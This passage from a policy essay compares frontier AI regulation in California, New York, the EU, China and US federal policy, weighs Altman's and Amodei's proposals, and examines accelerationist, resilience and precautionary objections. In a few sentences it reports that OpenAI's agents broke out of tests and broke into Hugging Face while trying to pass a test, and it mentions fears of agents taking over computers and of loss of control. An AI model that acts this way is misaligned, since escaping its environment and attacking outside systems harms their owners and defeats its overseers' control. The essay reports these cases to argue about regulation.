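| California (SB 53) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties if the developer earns over $500 million a year | Publish safety information and report serious incidents | Same duties |
| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Similar, with faster incident reports | Same duties |
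| European Union (AI Act) | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and keep it secure | Exempt from some paperwork, but only without systemic risk |
| United States (federal) | No statute on frontier models | Voluntary testing and commitments | Unrestricted after release |
| China | AI services offered to the public in China | Security assessment and registration for many services | Duties fall on whoever runs the service |

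California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also send summaries to the state about the risks from models they use only internally. This is valuable because developers use their most capable models only internally for the first months. The law does not give the state power to forbid a release.

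SB 53, as enacted in 2025, also contains the closest thing in American law to Altman's distinction. It defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

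The law draws the line in a different place from Premise 4. An accident that killed 60 people would be terrible, but it would be a bounded harm because society would recover. The law also leaves a gap by requiring that the harm come from a single incident. A thousand break-ins that cost $5 million each would do $5 billion of damage, yet each would fall far short of the legal threshold, even if the same flaw made them all possible.

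New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, it endorsed four more state bills, on independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats and the protection of children. California went further that week, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

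The AI Act exempts developers who publish models under a free licence from preparing some of the technical documents that others must, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. For those, the European Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. The Next Web reports that the EU has agreed to scale back the Act and that a team of 36 is responsible for enforcing it.

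China's 2023 rules apply to services that generate text or images for the Chinese public, but not to companies that develop a model without offering it to that public. Much of the required assessment concerns the content a service might produce, including about politics, so it is a poor test of whether a model could help someone attack a power grid abroad. China's economic planning agency said in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

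### Federal rules without a federal law

Congress had not passed a law on frontier models by early December. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) published a draft in June that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, auditors would examine OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. OpenAI supports another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

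The White House has relied on agreements and pressure. Six AI companies signed an accord there on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

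The government has nevertheless restricted particular models. OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to selected partners because the administration wanted a staggered release, and opened it to the public in July after officials approved. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 briefly when the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using them. This restriction by type of user was blunt because it interrupted the service itself.

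These episodes resemble licensing, although no statute created a licence. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, had warned in June that Trump's executive order on AI could turn testing into a permit system nobody had voted for, because it made the testing process classified. He preferred open testing by CAISI, the civilian agency that evaluates AI models. He has a good point, because a company can dispute a refusal if it can read the criteria. Otherwise it depends on officials' goodwill and has a reason to keep quiet.

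### Altman's proposals

For years, Altman has wanted to exempt smaller models from licensing. In May 2023 he told the US Senate that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability. That month, he and two OpenAI colleagues wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that companies and open-source projects should be able to build models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits. In May 2025 he went further and told senators that making companies get government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

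OpenAI moved back towards supporting binding rules in 2026. In June it published a blueprint for a federal law that would build on state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and proposed CAISI as the main institution for frontier safety. Altman told Axios that he expected Congress to set up a "basic framework" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

Then, on 9 September, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, used *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) to call for mandatory, capability-based national rules on OpenAI's behalf. His requests include independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, monitoring for misaligned behaviour, prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls, and "alignment-evaluation gates" that a model would have to go through before deployment.

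The Next Web observes that large laboratories already do everything on this list, so the rules would cost them little, while a smaller company would have to build a new department to comply. That is a fair warning about which companies the rules should cover, but it isn't an objection to the duties themselves. OpenAI's models had been breaking out of tests that summer, and a legal duty to report it would have helped people outside the company.

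### Amodei's proposals

In June, Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared advanced AI to aircraft, which regulators test before anyone may fly them. Under his proposal, a qualified outside tester would check every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a public agency or a private firm that the government authorises. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the release or reverse it. To prevent abuse, this power would cover only those four dangers and would come with protections against political favouritism.

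By September, Amodei thought that testing finished models was not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults might take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

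His answer was "pacing", by which he means giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it. He proposed three steps:

- Embedded evaluators: outside experts work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, and check how it trains models as well as the finished products. Some bank supervisors already work this way.
- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
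- Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei saw little use for a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He argues that today's models show the relevant faults, so an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

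At the end of November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

Unlike every threshold described so far, a speed limit restricts the change from one model to the next. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that a laboratory work out how fast it could advance while staying safe under its current procedures, then promise not to go faster. The laboratory could exceed this limit if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less careful competitor. That exception is understandable, but every company in a race tends to believe it is the careful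 one. According to the introduction to an essay by the think tank Institute for Progress on the blog Noahpinion, the biggest question in the pacing debate is now whether to curb AI's use in designing better AI.

Anthropic has taken some steps alone. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei wants a law because one company's restraint has very little effect on the speed of the industry.

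### What separates the two positions

Altman and Amodei would both exempt smaller models, and Altman endorsed Amodei's September call on the day it appeared. Stanciuc reports that Altman also offered outside testers the same access as OpenAI's staff. The two still disagree, mostly about what happens to models above the threshold.

The line between accepted and refused risks is clearest in what a rule allows after a model fails its test. Under Amodei's June plan, an official could stop the release. OpenAI has asked for gates, which could mean either a duty to run an evaluation or a power to act on the result. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found only the duty in a framework built around mandatory CAISI testing. The evaluator can't block deployment, and if CAISI misses a deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. The institute concludes that such a requirement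 can be no stronger than the agency's staffing allows. A government that means to refuse catastrophic risks needs the power to block a release, because open weights can't be recalled if a bad report comes out afterward.

Amodei also wants the law to limit the speed of progress inside laboratories. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development where the risks are unacceptable, and has said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely. The Next Web calls that "a commitment to nobody". Since much of the danger arises before release, the difference between a legal limit and a company's promise matters more than exactly where any threshold is set.

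Amodei and OpenAI also differ over the role of the states. Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further in most areas, and he would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they have followed the rules. OpenAI supports state laws as a model for Congress to adopt later, but has cautioned states against straying into technical reviews and national security. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes Amodei on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sensibly suggests that Congress could override state rules on ordinary matters such as deepfakes and the labelling of AI content, but not on frontier safety.

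None of Amodei's proposals would give AI to a single laboratory, the arrangement Altman called unacceptable. A more realistic worry is that rules that are expensive to follow would leave only a few companies able to compete. Amodei has said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies while helping smaller ones. According to Fortune (2026), many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to cutting-edge models.

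Those exemptions protect competition, but a company with 200 employees and hardly any revenue can publish weights as dangerous as a large company's, especially if it distilled them from the large company's model. Tests for the four dangers in Amodei's plan should take place whatever the company's size. Size should affect who pays for them, perhaps with public money for small developers.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's role rather than to slower development. Anthropic was leading the AI race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, so Karpf thinks it should not decide how fast its competitors develop AI. The objection is strongest against voluntary agreements between companies and weaker against a law that also binds Anthropic.

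### Splitting one model by user

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and said that both use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. An earlier version, Fable 5, sent some risky requests to a weaker model.

This arrangement is close to what supporters of the bounded-risk position want. The public gets nearly all the benefits, specialists get the rest, and Anthropic can tighten the safeguards overnight if they fail. But it depends heavily on the filter, the software that decides which requests are dangerous. The filter could fail by letting anyone who words a request cleverly use Fable as if it were Mythos, or by refusing to help a student with ordinary homework on viruses. Three weeks after the launch, Amodei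 said that Anthropic, which sells access to its models, would not release any new frontier model to the general public until its misuse filters had improved.

Anthropic also chooses who counts as trusted. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may have a better reason to use Mythos than a large bank, but fewer documents to prove it. A public body could set the criteria and hear appeals, which would address part of Altman's concern about private control.

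### Splitting one model by knowledge

Moonshot can't screen the users of an open-weight model, so before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

The score rose by 48 points from one model to the next. It would have risen by 57.5 if the material had not been removed, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the gain. Test percentages don't translate directly into danger, and the last few points may represent the hardest attacks. Still, the filtered model's score of 81% is far closer to the unfiltered version's score than to its predecessor's.

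This is probably because hacking draws on general skill. A model that can analyse how a program works, plan a long task and correct its own mistakes will be able to find many security flaws, even if its training data included no hacking manuals. Removing that general skill would remove most of what customers want. Biology may be easier to handle this way, because making a pathogen depends more on specialised facts that few users need, though someone who downloads the model could try to train those facts back in.

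Moonshot deserves some credit for giving up part of its score when no law required it. But its experience suggests that, at least in cybersecurity, developers can't remove only the dangerous part of a highly capable model before publishing it.

### When an open model catches up

Suppose a company finishes training model A in January, using 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Testers find that A can attack power grids without human help, and everyone agrees that it is too dangerous to release. In July, a foreign company publishes the weights of model B, which can do the same. Open models have been trailing closed ones by about six months.

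**A compute threshold** may miss B. If the compute needed for an ability halves every eight months, six months of progress reduces it from 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to about 9 × 10²⁵. California's law covered A but doesn't cover B. The European law covers B, and its exemption for open models doesn't apply, so the developer has to test B and reduce its risks. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the law, but it can't retrieve the copies of B.

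**A capability test** treats A and B alike, since both can attack power grids. It could stop B from being published in any country that requires the test first. If B's developer works in a country without that requirement, the country that restricted A will still face attackers who use B.

**A rule based on distance from the frontier** will probably allow B's release. By July the best laboratories have finished something stronger, so B is an ordinary model six months behind. The company may then ask to release A as well, arguing that A adds nothing to what B has already made available. It would be right about the marginal risk, but the power grid would have the same exposure that everyone refused to accept in January.

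**Restriction by user** gives the grid's operators time to prepare. They can use A from January to find their own weaknesses, and by July they may have repaired the worst. After that, the restriction on A mainly inconveniences honest people, because criminals can use B.

Restricting only frontier models therefore gains about six months to prepare for each dangerous ability. That may be enough time to patch an online bank, but it isn't enough to replace old control equipment in thousands of substations, or to develop, make and deliver a vaccine against an unknown virus.

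### Following the frontier or holding a fixed level

A threshold that rises with the frontier keeps regulation narrow. Few models are restricted at any time, last year's models become available to everyone, and regulators can concentrate on a handful of companies. This works well for harms that society has decided to accept. But it can't rule out any risk for long, because it eventually permits every ability, whether or not anyone has learned to defend against it.

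A threshold fixed at a level of danger has the opposite weakness, because more developers reach it as training gets cheaper. If an ability costs $1 billion to train today, and the cost halves every eight months, it will cost about $1 million in under seven years. A rule that once applied to five companies would then apply to thousands of businesses and universities, and to models that are no longer at the frontier. Enforcing it might require the kind of surveillance that Premise 3 warns against.

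As long as training keeps getting cheaper, a rule can't both apply only to frontier models and keep ruling out the same dangers. This tradeoff applies to Premise 5.

The best compromise is to set the threshold by what a model can do and to relax it when defences improve, rather than when better models appear. Each restricted ability would have its own condition for release. Help with attacking power grids might become acceptable once most operators could survive an attack aided by a model as good as B. Help with building a contagious virus would stay restricted until countries could detect and contain an outbreak quickly, however old the model was. Regulators would have to publish the conditions and review them regularly, since an agency that can extend a restriction without giving reasons may never lift one. SB 53 already requires a yearly review of whether its definitions of frontier models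 and developers still fit the technology, but that review doesn't cover how well society can defend itself.

This compromise still depends on similar limits in the countries where companies train open models. In November Amodei praised the White House for agreeing with China on a hotline to report AI incidents. Washington could learn through a hotline that someone has misused B, but only a shared rule on testing before publication could have kept B from being published.

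## The accelerationist objection that too much is refused

A threshold that regulators relax only when defences improve could keep some useful models from the public for years. Accelerationists think this refuses too much. They argue that people will die because of the delay, and that the feared catastrophe is too speculative to justify limits now. If either argument succeeds, it defeats Premise 4, the claim that society should refuse catastrophic risks whatever the benefits. Accelerationists also argue that people make a technology safe by using it, and that regulators and established companies will stretch the word "catastrophic" to suit themselves. These two arguments count against Premise 5, which relies on rules that restrict only frontier models.

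### From e/acc to the White House

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began among anonymous Twitter accounts in 2022. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. The best-known founder of e/acc posted as Beff Jezos until *Forbes* identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. Verdon and his allies held that the universe tends towards systems that capture and use more energy, that markets and technology are such systems, and that people should therefore help them grow. But such a tendency need not be good for anyone living in the universe, and the arguments that reached politics were more ordinary.

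The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made several accelerationist objections in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He listed the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress, and called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been slowed down, "a form of murder". In July 2024 he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, explained why they were backing Donald Trump for president. Their complaints included the Biden administration's AI policies. Mike Masnick, who writes the blog Techdirt, argued in June 2026 that they had really wanted access to power, and that Trump was by then shutting AI down himself. That overstates what Trump did, but his administration did restrict particular models that summer.

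When Dario Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development in September 2026, Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, as Karpf notes. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March, did not. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, since they are the frontier. The easiest way not to build superintelligence, he wrote, "is for you to agree not to build it". But he opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", as well as any approval process that would supersede product liability.

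Sacks objects to requiring the slowdown by law but would leave companies free to slow down voluntarily. That may be difficult. Competition law often forbids rivals to agree to hold back a product, so companies that want to slow down together might need the exemption he rejects. A company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies described this pressure.

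Some accelerationist arguments support pacing. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums one up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". An accelerationist might also favour pacing for fear that a disaster would turn the public against AI. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American utilities went more than thirty years without starting to build a new reactor, although rising costs had already deterred many of them.

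### The cost of delay

The most careful argument that delay kills comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people that AI could be an existential danger. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. Someone who declines to play roulette goes on living. Bostrom compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. The argument has four premises:

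1. Without superintelligence, nearly everyone now alive will die within some decades.
2. Superintelligence that works as hoped would let people live far longer.
3. The interests of people who already exist should settle the matter.
4. Past a certain point, waiting loses more lives to ordinary deaths than it saves by making AI safer.

It follows that society should accept a substantial risk instead of waiting for a very small one.

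Bostrom gives people 40 more years on average without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which works out at roughly 1,400 years. Launching at once then increases life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, which means p < 97%

where p is the chance that AI kills everyone. This is the break-even risk again, with years of life in place of wellbeing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or one third.

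Hardly anyone would accept a 97% chance of death for a 3% chance of a very long life. Bostrom allows for this in a version of his model where each extra year of life counts for less than the one before. The best launch date is then later, but seldom by much.

Policymakers can also choose when to launch. In Bostrom's basic timing model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year while ordinary deaths continue. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it saves more expected years of life than those deaths take away. The best delay is

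(1/r) × ln[ p × (d₀ + r) / (d₀ − d₁) ]

Here p is the risk at the start, d₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), and d₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The rate of safety progress is r = −ln(1 − g), where g is the share of the risk that a year's research removes. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching immediately. With a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives these results:

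| Share of the risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 10% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

The longest delays make sense when research moves at a moderate speed. If it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worth it, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

The model overstates the harm of a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's population. The model uses a constant death rate of 2.5% because that gives people 40 more years on average. Real death rates start low and rise with age, so the model counts more than three times as many deaths in the first year of waiting as would occur. With realistic rates, the best delay in the 10% row is closer to ten years than to eight months, and in the 50% row it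 is about four years. The error matters because the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research is a short delay.

People who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about how fast safety research can go. Amodei expects it to make a great deal of progress in that year or two. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. The formula gives a different launch date for each estimate, but it can't show which estimate is right.

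The fuller models in Bostrom's paper often favour a pause of some months or a few years once a sufficiently capable system exists, rather than immediate full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest just after that point, because researchers can then study the system itself. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The gate that Premise 5 requires between a finished frontier model and its release would fit well with his advice to deploy slowly.

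He mostly objects to pauses that governments impose badly. Work might move to less careful countries or into military programmes, officials might build a system of controls that outlasts its purpose, or a brief moratorium might quietly become permanent. He finds it more attractive for a leading company to use some of its lead to take precautions, since that pause ends when a rival catches up. He also says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

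Bostrom's argument depends most on premise 3, that the interests of existing people should decide. His earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which also counts potential future lives, argues against extreme haste. It conservatively estimates that every second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses about 100 trillion potential human lives, but concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it, while extinction would lose all of it, so cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth waiting ten million years.

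The two papers are consistent, because one counts everyone who might ever live and the other counts only people alive today. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that other important factors would affect which date is best overall. An earlier paper, Binder (2021), *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, similarly finds that risks of a few per cent can be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Anyone who wants their unborn grandchildren to have lives has reason to think that counting only people alive today is too narrow, even if they don't care about distant galaxies.

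People alive today also disagree about the gamble. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing and finds that position abhorrent. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom notes that the old, sick and poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable. A surgeon would ask each patient for consent, but a launch would impose the gamble on everyone at once, including those who had refused.

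Accelerationists often weigh today's deaths, which are certain, against a catastrophe they call speculative. But the claim that AI would prevent those deaths is also a forecast about the same untested systems. Cures also have to be tested. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, discuss the objection that clinical trials, not drug discovery, hold medicine back, and ask how to make testing faster. If trials can handle only so many drugs a year, speeding them up could save more lives than finishing a frontier model sooner.

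Specialised medical AI could also weaken the case for rushing to superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that age-related decline could be slowed by 90% within five years without superintelligence, waiting 50 years for superintelligence might make sense, because most of them would still be alive. A society worried about deaths from delay could therefore leave medical tools unrestricted, pay for faster trials, and still hold back the most dangerous general models. The argument about the harm of delay is another reason to reject the literal reading of Premise 4, but it is a much weaker objection to a ceiling on risk.

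### Learning safety from use

In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle as a rival to the precautionary principle. He wanted people who propose a restriction to carry the burden of proof, to count the opportunities it would destroy as well as the harms it would prevent, and to deal with known threats before hypothetical ones. *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), by the policy analyst Adam Thierer, similarly argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies and that society should solve problems as they appear.

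The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky supplied much of the reasoning behind this objection in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Nobody can foresee every fault in a new technology. Many show up only when people use it, and those people then learn to fix them. If a regulator demands proof of safety before allowing any use, the developer cannot gather that proof, and the lack of evidence becomes a reason to keep the restriction.

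*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives two good examples from AI. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved alarmingly in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected people to talk to it for more than a few turns. The public found the fault within days. The second example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices in which automated trading seems to have played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast.

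In both cases people survived the error, noticed it and could correct it. Share prices recovered most of their losses the same day, and Microsoft could shorten its chatbot's conversations because it ran the service. The argument therefore supports hosted access much better than open weights. It doesn't cover errors that leave nobody able to learn from them. Thierer himself makes an exception for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He could therefore accept a version of Premise 4, although he asks for far more evidence than most people worried about AI can offer.

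People can learn from a technology's use even when it is released gradually. Self-driving cars improve by driving, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developing the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round of testing could expand. Staged release of a frontier model works on the same principle. However, caution can continue after the reasons for it have gone. The "missing quadrant" essay criticises continued resistance to self-driving cars that are already safer than human drivers. This is another reason to publish the conditions for lifting a restriction and to let somebody collect evidence on whether they have been met.

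### Doubts about the catastrophe

Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023) that fear of AI deciding to kill humanity is a category error, because AI is code that people write and control. Sceptics in autumn 2026 were mostly more careful. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) called anxiety about AI rational but the previous ten days of debate "absurd and irresponsible". Archer and Suhendra (2026) make the claim in their title, *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, but add that AIs "still pose risks". Neither 2026 essay's opening claim is accelerationist, though accelerationists can use both.

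Accelerationists argue that limits on frontier models do some harm today, whereas no AI has yet caused a catastrophe. Anyone can imagine a disaster, they say, so a government that restricts technology because of imagined disasters will always have a reason to do so. They think governments should wait for evidence before imposing limits.

Even the sceptical forecasters described earlier put the chance of extinction from AI far above one in a billion. This reply would be strong if the chance were that small. AI can also be dangerous without "going rogue" as in a film. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass a test. Andreessen's point about code also fails, because most of a model's behaviour comes from training.

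The claim that catastrophe is speculative is also hard to reconcile with the claim that delay kills. AI could save 170,000 people a day only if it soon became powerful enough to transform medicine and reverse ageing, and AI that powerful would be harmless only if it remained easy to control. An accelerationist who believes in the cures therefore needs a separate reason to expect control to be easy. Bostrom avoids this problem by granting that the risk may be high.

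Measurements give sceptics better support. Many forecasts of sudden danger assume that AI will soon automate AI research. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced. If agents still can't do open-ended research, there may be more time than the forecasts allow. But Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so they plan to repeat the tests with better models. They are right to keep measuring, because the failure of one generation of agents is a poor reason to assume that the next will fail too.

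### An elastic word

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an odd alliance behind American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers quietly welcomed them because the closures increased their illegal sales. Andreessen applied the idea to AI in his June 2023 essay, arguing that sincere people warn of catastrophe and large companies use the warnings to obtain rules that keep out competitors. An agency that enforces the rules gains staff and influence by interpreting them broadly. Since "catastrophic" has no natural boundary, a limit meant for a few frontier models will spread to other models.

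There is some evidence for this objection. California's SB 53 already applies the word "catastrophic" to incidents from which society could plainly recover. OpenAI withheld a model in 2019 that looks harmless now. Sacks made the same complaint about incumbents when he spoke of a cartel, and Constantin reports that Sacks also questioned the independence of the evaluator METR.

Sacks would rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a faulty product can claim compensation from its maker. From 9 December 2026, European rules extend strict product liability to standalone software, so a claimant must show that a defect caused the harm but need not prove carelessness. One advantage of liability over licensing is that courts look at actual damage, so nobody has to decide in advance what counts as catastrophic.

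But a company can pay only what it has. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and its new model has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster:

expected harm to society: 1% × $5 trillion = $50 billion

expected cost to the company: 1% × $500 billion = $5 billion

A $10 billion safety measure that removed the danger would be worth it for society, but the company would lose money by paying for it. Liability deters scams and ordinary software failures well, because companies can afford to compensate the victims. It deters catastrophes least, and after a permanent loss of control there might be no courts left to hear a claim. Compulsory insurance would help with mid-sized harms, but no insurer could cover the worst ones.

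Officials can stretch the meaning of an elastic word, but lawmakers can reduce that danger by not relying on the word. A statute can list the dangerous abilities it covers, set numerical thresholds, expire unless legislators renew it, and let companies appeal. Officials might still find ways to stretch the law, but to extend a list in the statute they would have to persuade a legislature. Karpf shares Sacks's suspicion that AI companies write rules for their own benefit, but draws the opposite conclusion. He wants outside regulation instead of self-policing, because he thinks that letting a few unrestricted companies race for customers and investors is likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

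### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Others oppose limits on who may have AI without wanting to speed up its development. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in July 2023, when governments were considering licences for large models. He argued that a general AI model, like a computer, can serve almost any purpose, so nobody can guarantee its safety without controlling everyone who might run it, and that such control would concentrate power. He took seriously the possibility that AI would become extremely powerful, which was partly why he refused to leave it to a few people. He preferred to regulate harmful uses and to proceed with humility.

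Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for what they call resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm when many people have a dangerous technology. Non-proliferation, a term from nuclear arms control, instead means preventing harm by limiting how many people can obtain the technology. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, often has no way to distinguish a shop from a thief. Whichever model wrote the message, an email filter can check where it came from, and a bank can delay the payment.

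In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a tool that people can and should continue to control, and compare it to electricity and the internet. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They expect the largest effects to take decades because organisations change slowly. Factories needed about 40 years to get much benefit from electric power because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Slow adoption would leave time to adapt. They argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

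Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani developed the position in November 2026, when they announced a research organisation called STABL. In their essay, they sort opinion by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. Many heads of AI companies take only the power seriously. So do some of the industry's harshest critics, who therefore see slower progress in AI as the main way to stay safe. People who take only the obstacles seriously tend to defend existing professions and institutions as they are. The missing position is to take both seriously. Kapoor, Narayanan and Bommasani call resilience the most neglected defence and say it "must become central".

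This is a better challenge to Premise 5 than most accelerationist arguments because it starts from a real limit on what restrictions can achieve. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, restricting frontier models can only provide time to build defences.

Resilience also has weak points. The obstacles to adopting AI slow hospitals more than criminals, so attackers can adopt it in weeks while institutions take years. Some defences, above all vaccines, are slow to build even when people badly want them. And a society can recover only if people keep enough control to rebuild it, which they would lose in an AI takeover.

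The two approaches therefore depend on each other more than their names suggest. Kapoor and colleagues themselves grant that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", but they object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself.

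## The precautionary objection that too much is accepted

Restricting only the newest models gives society a few months to prepare for each one. Precautionary critics, who reject Premises 1 and 5, think this is far too little time and want evidence that a model is safe before the public gets access to it. Many would still let the public keep the AI it already has.

### A shared cause

The scams that Altman would accept and the loss of control he would refuse may both come from the same business. The argument has three premises:

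1. Selling AI to the public brings in the money that companies spend on stronger models.
2. Competition for customers makes each company hurry.
3. Hurrying leads to systems that nobody can control.

If all three are true, keeping the mass market also means keeping the race. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign page fronted by popular video makers, lists scams and deepfakes alongside loss of control, and describes a handful of companies racing without oversight. It calls for a global slowdown through international agreements.

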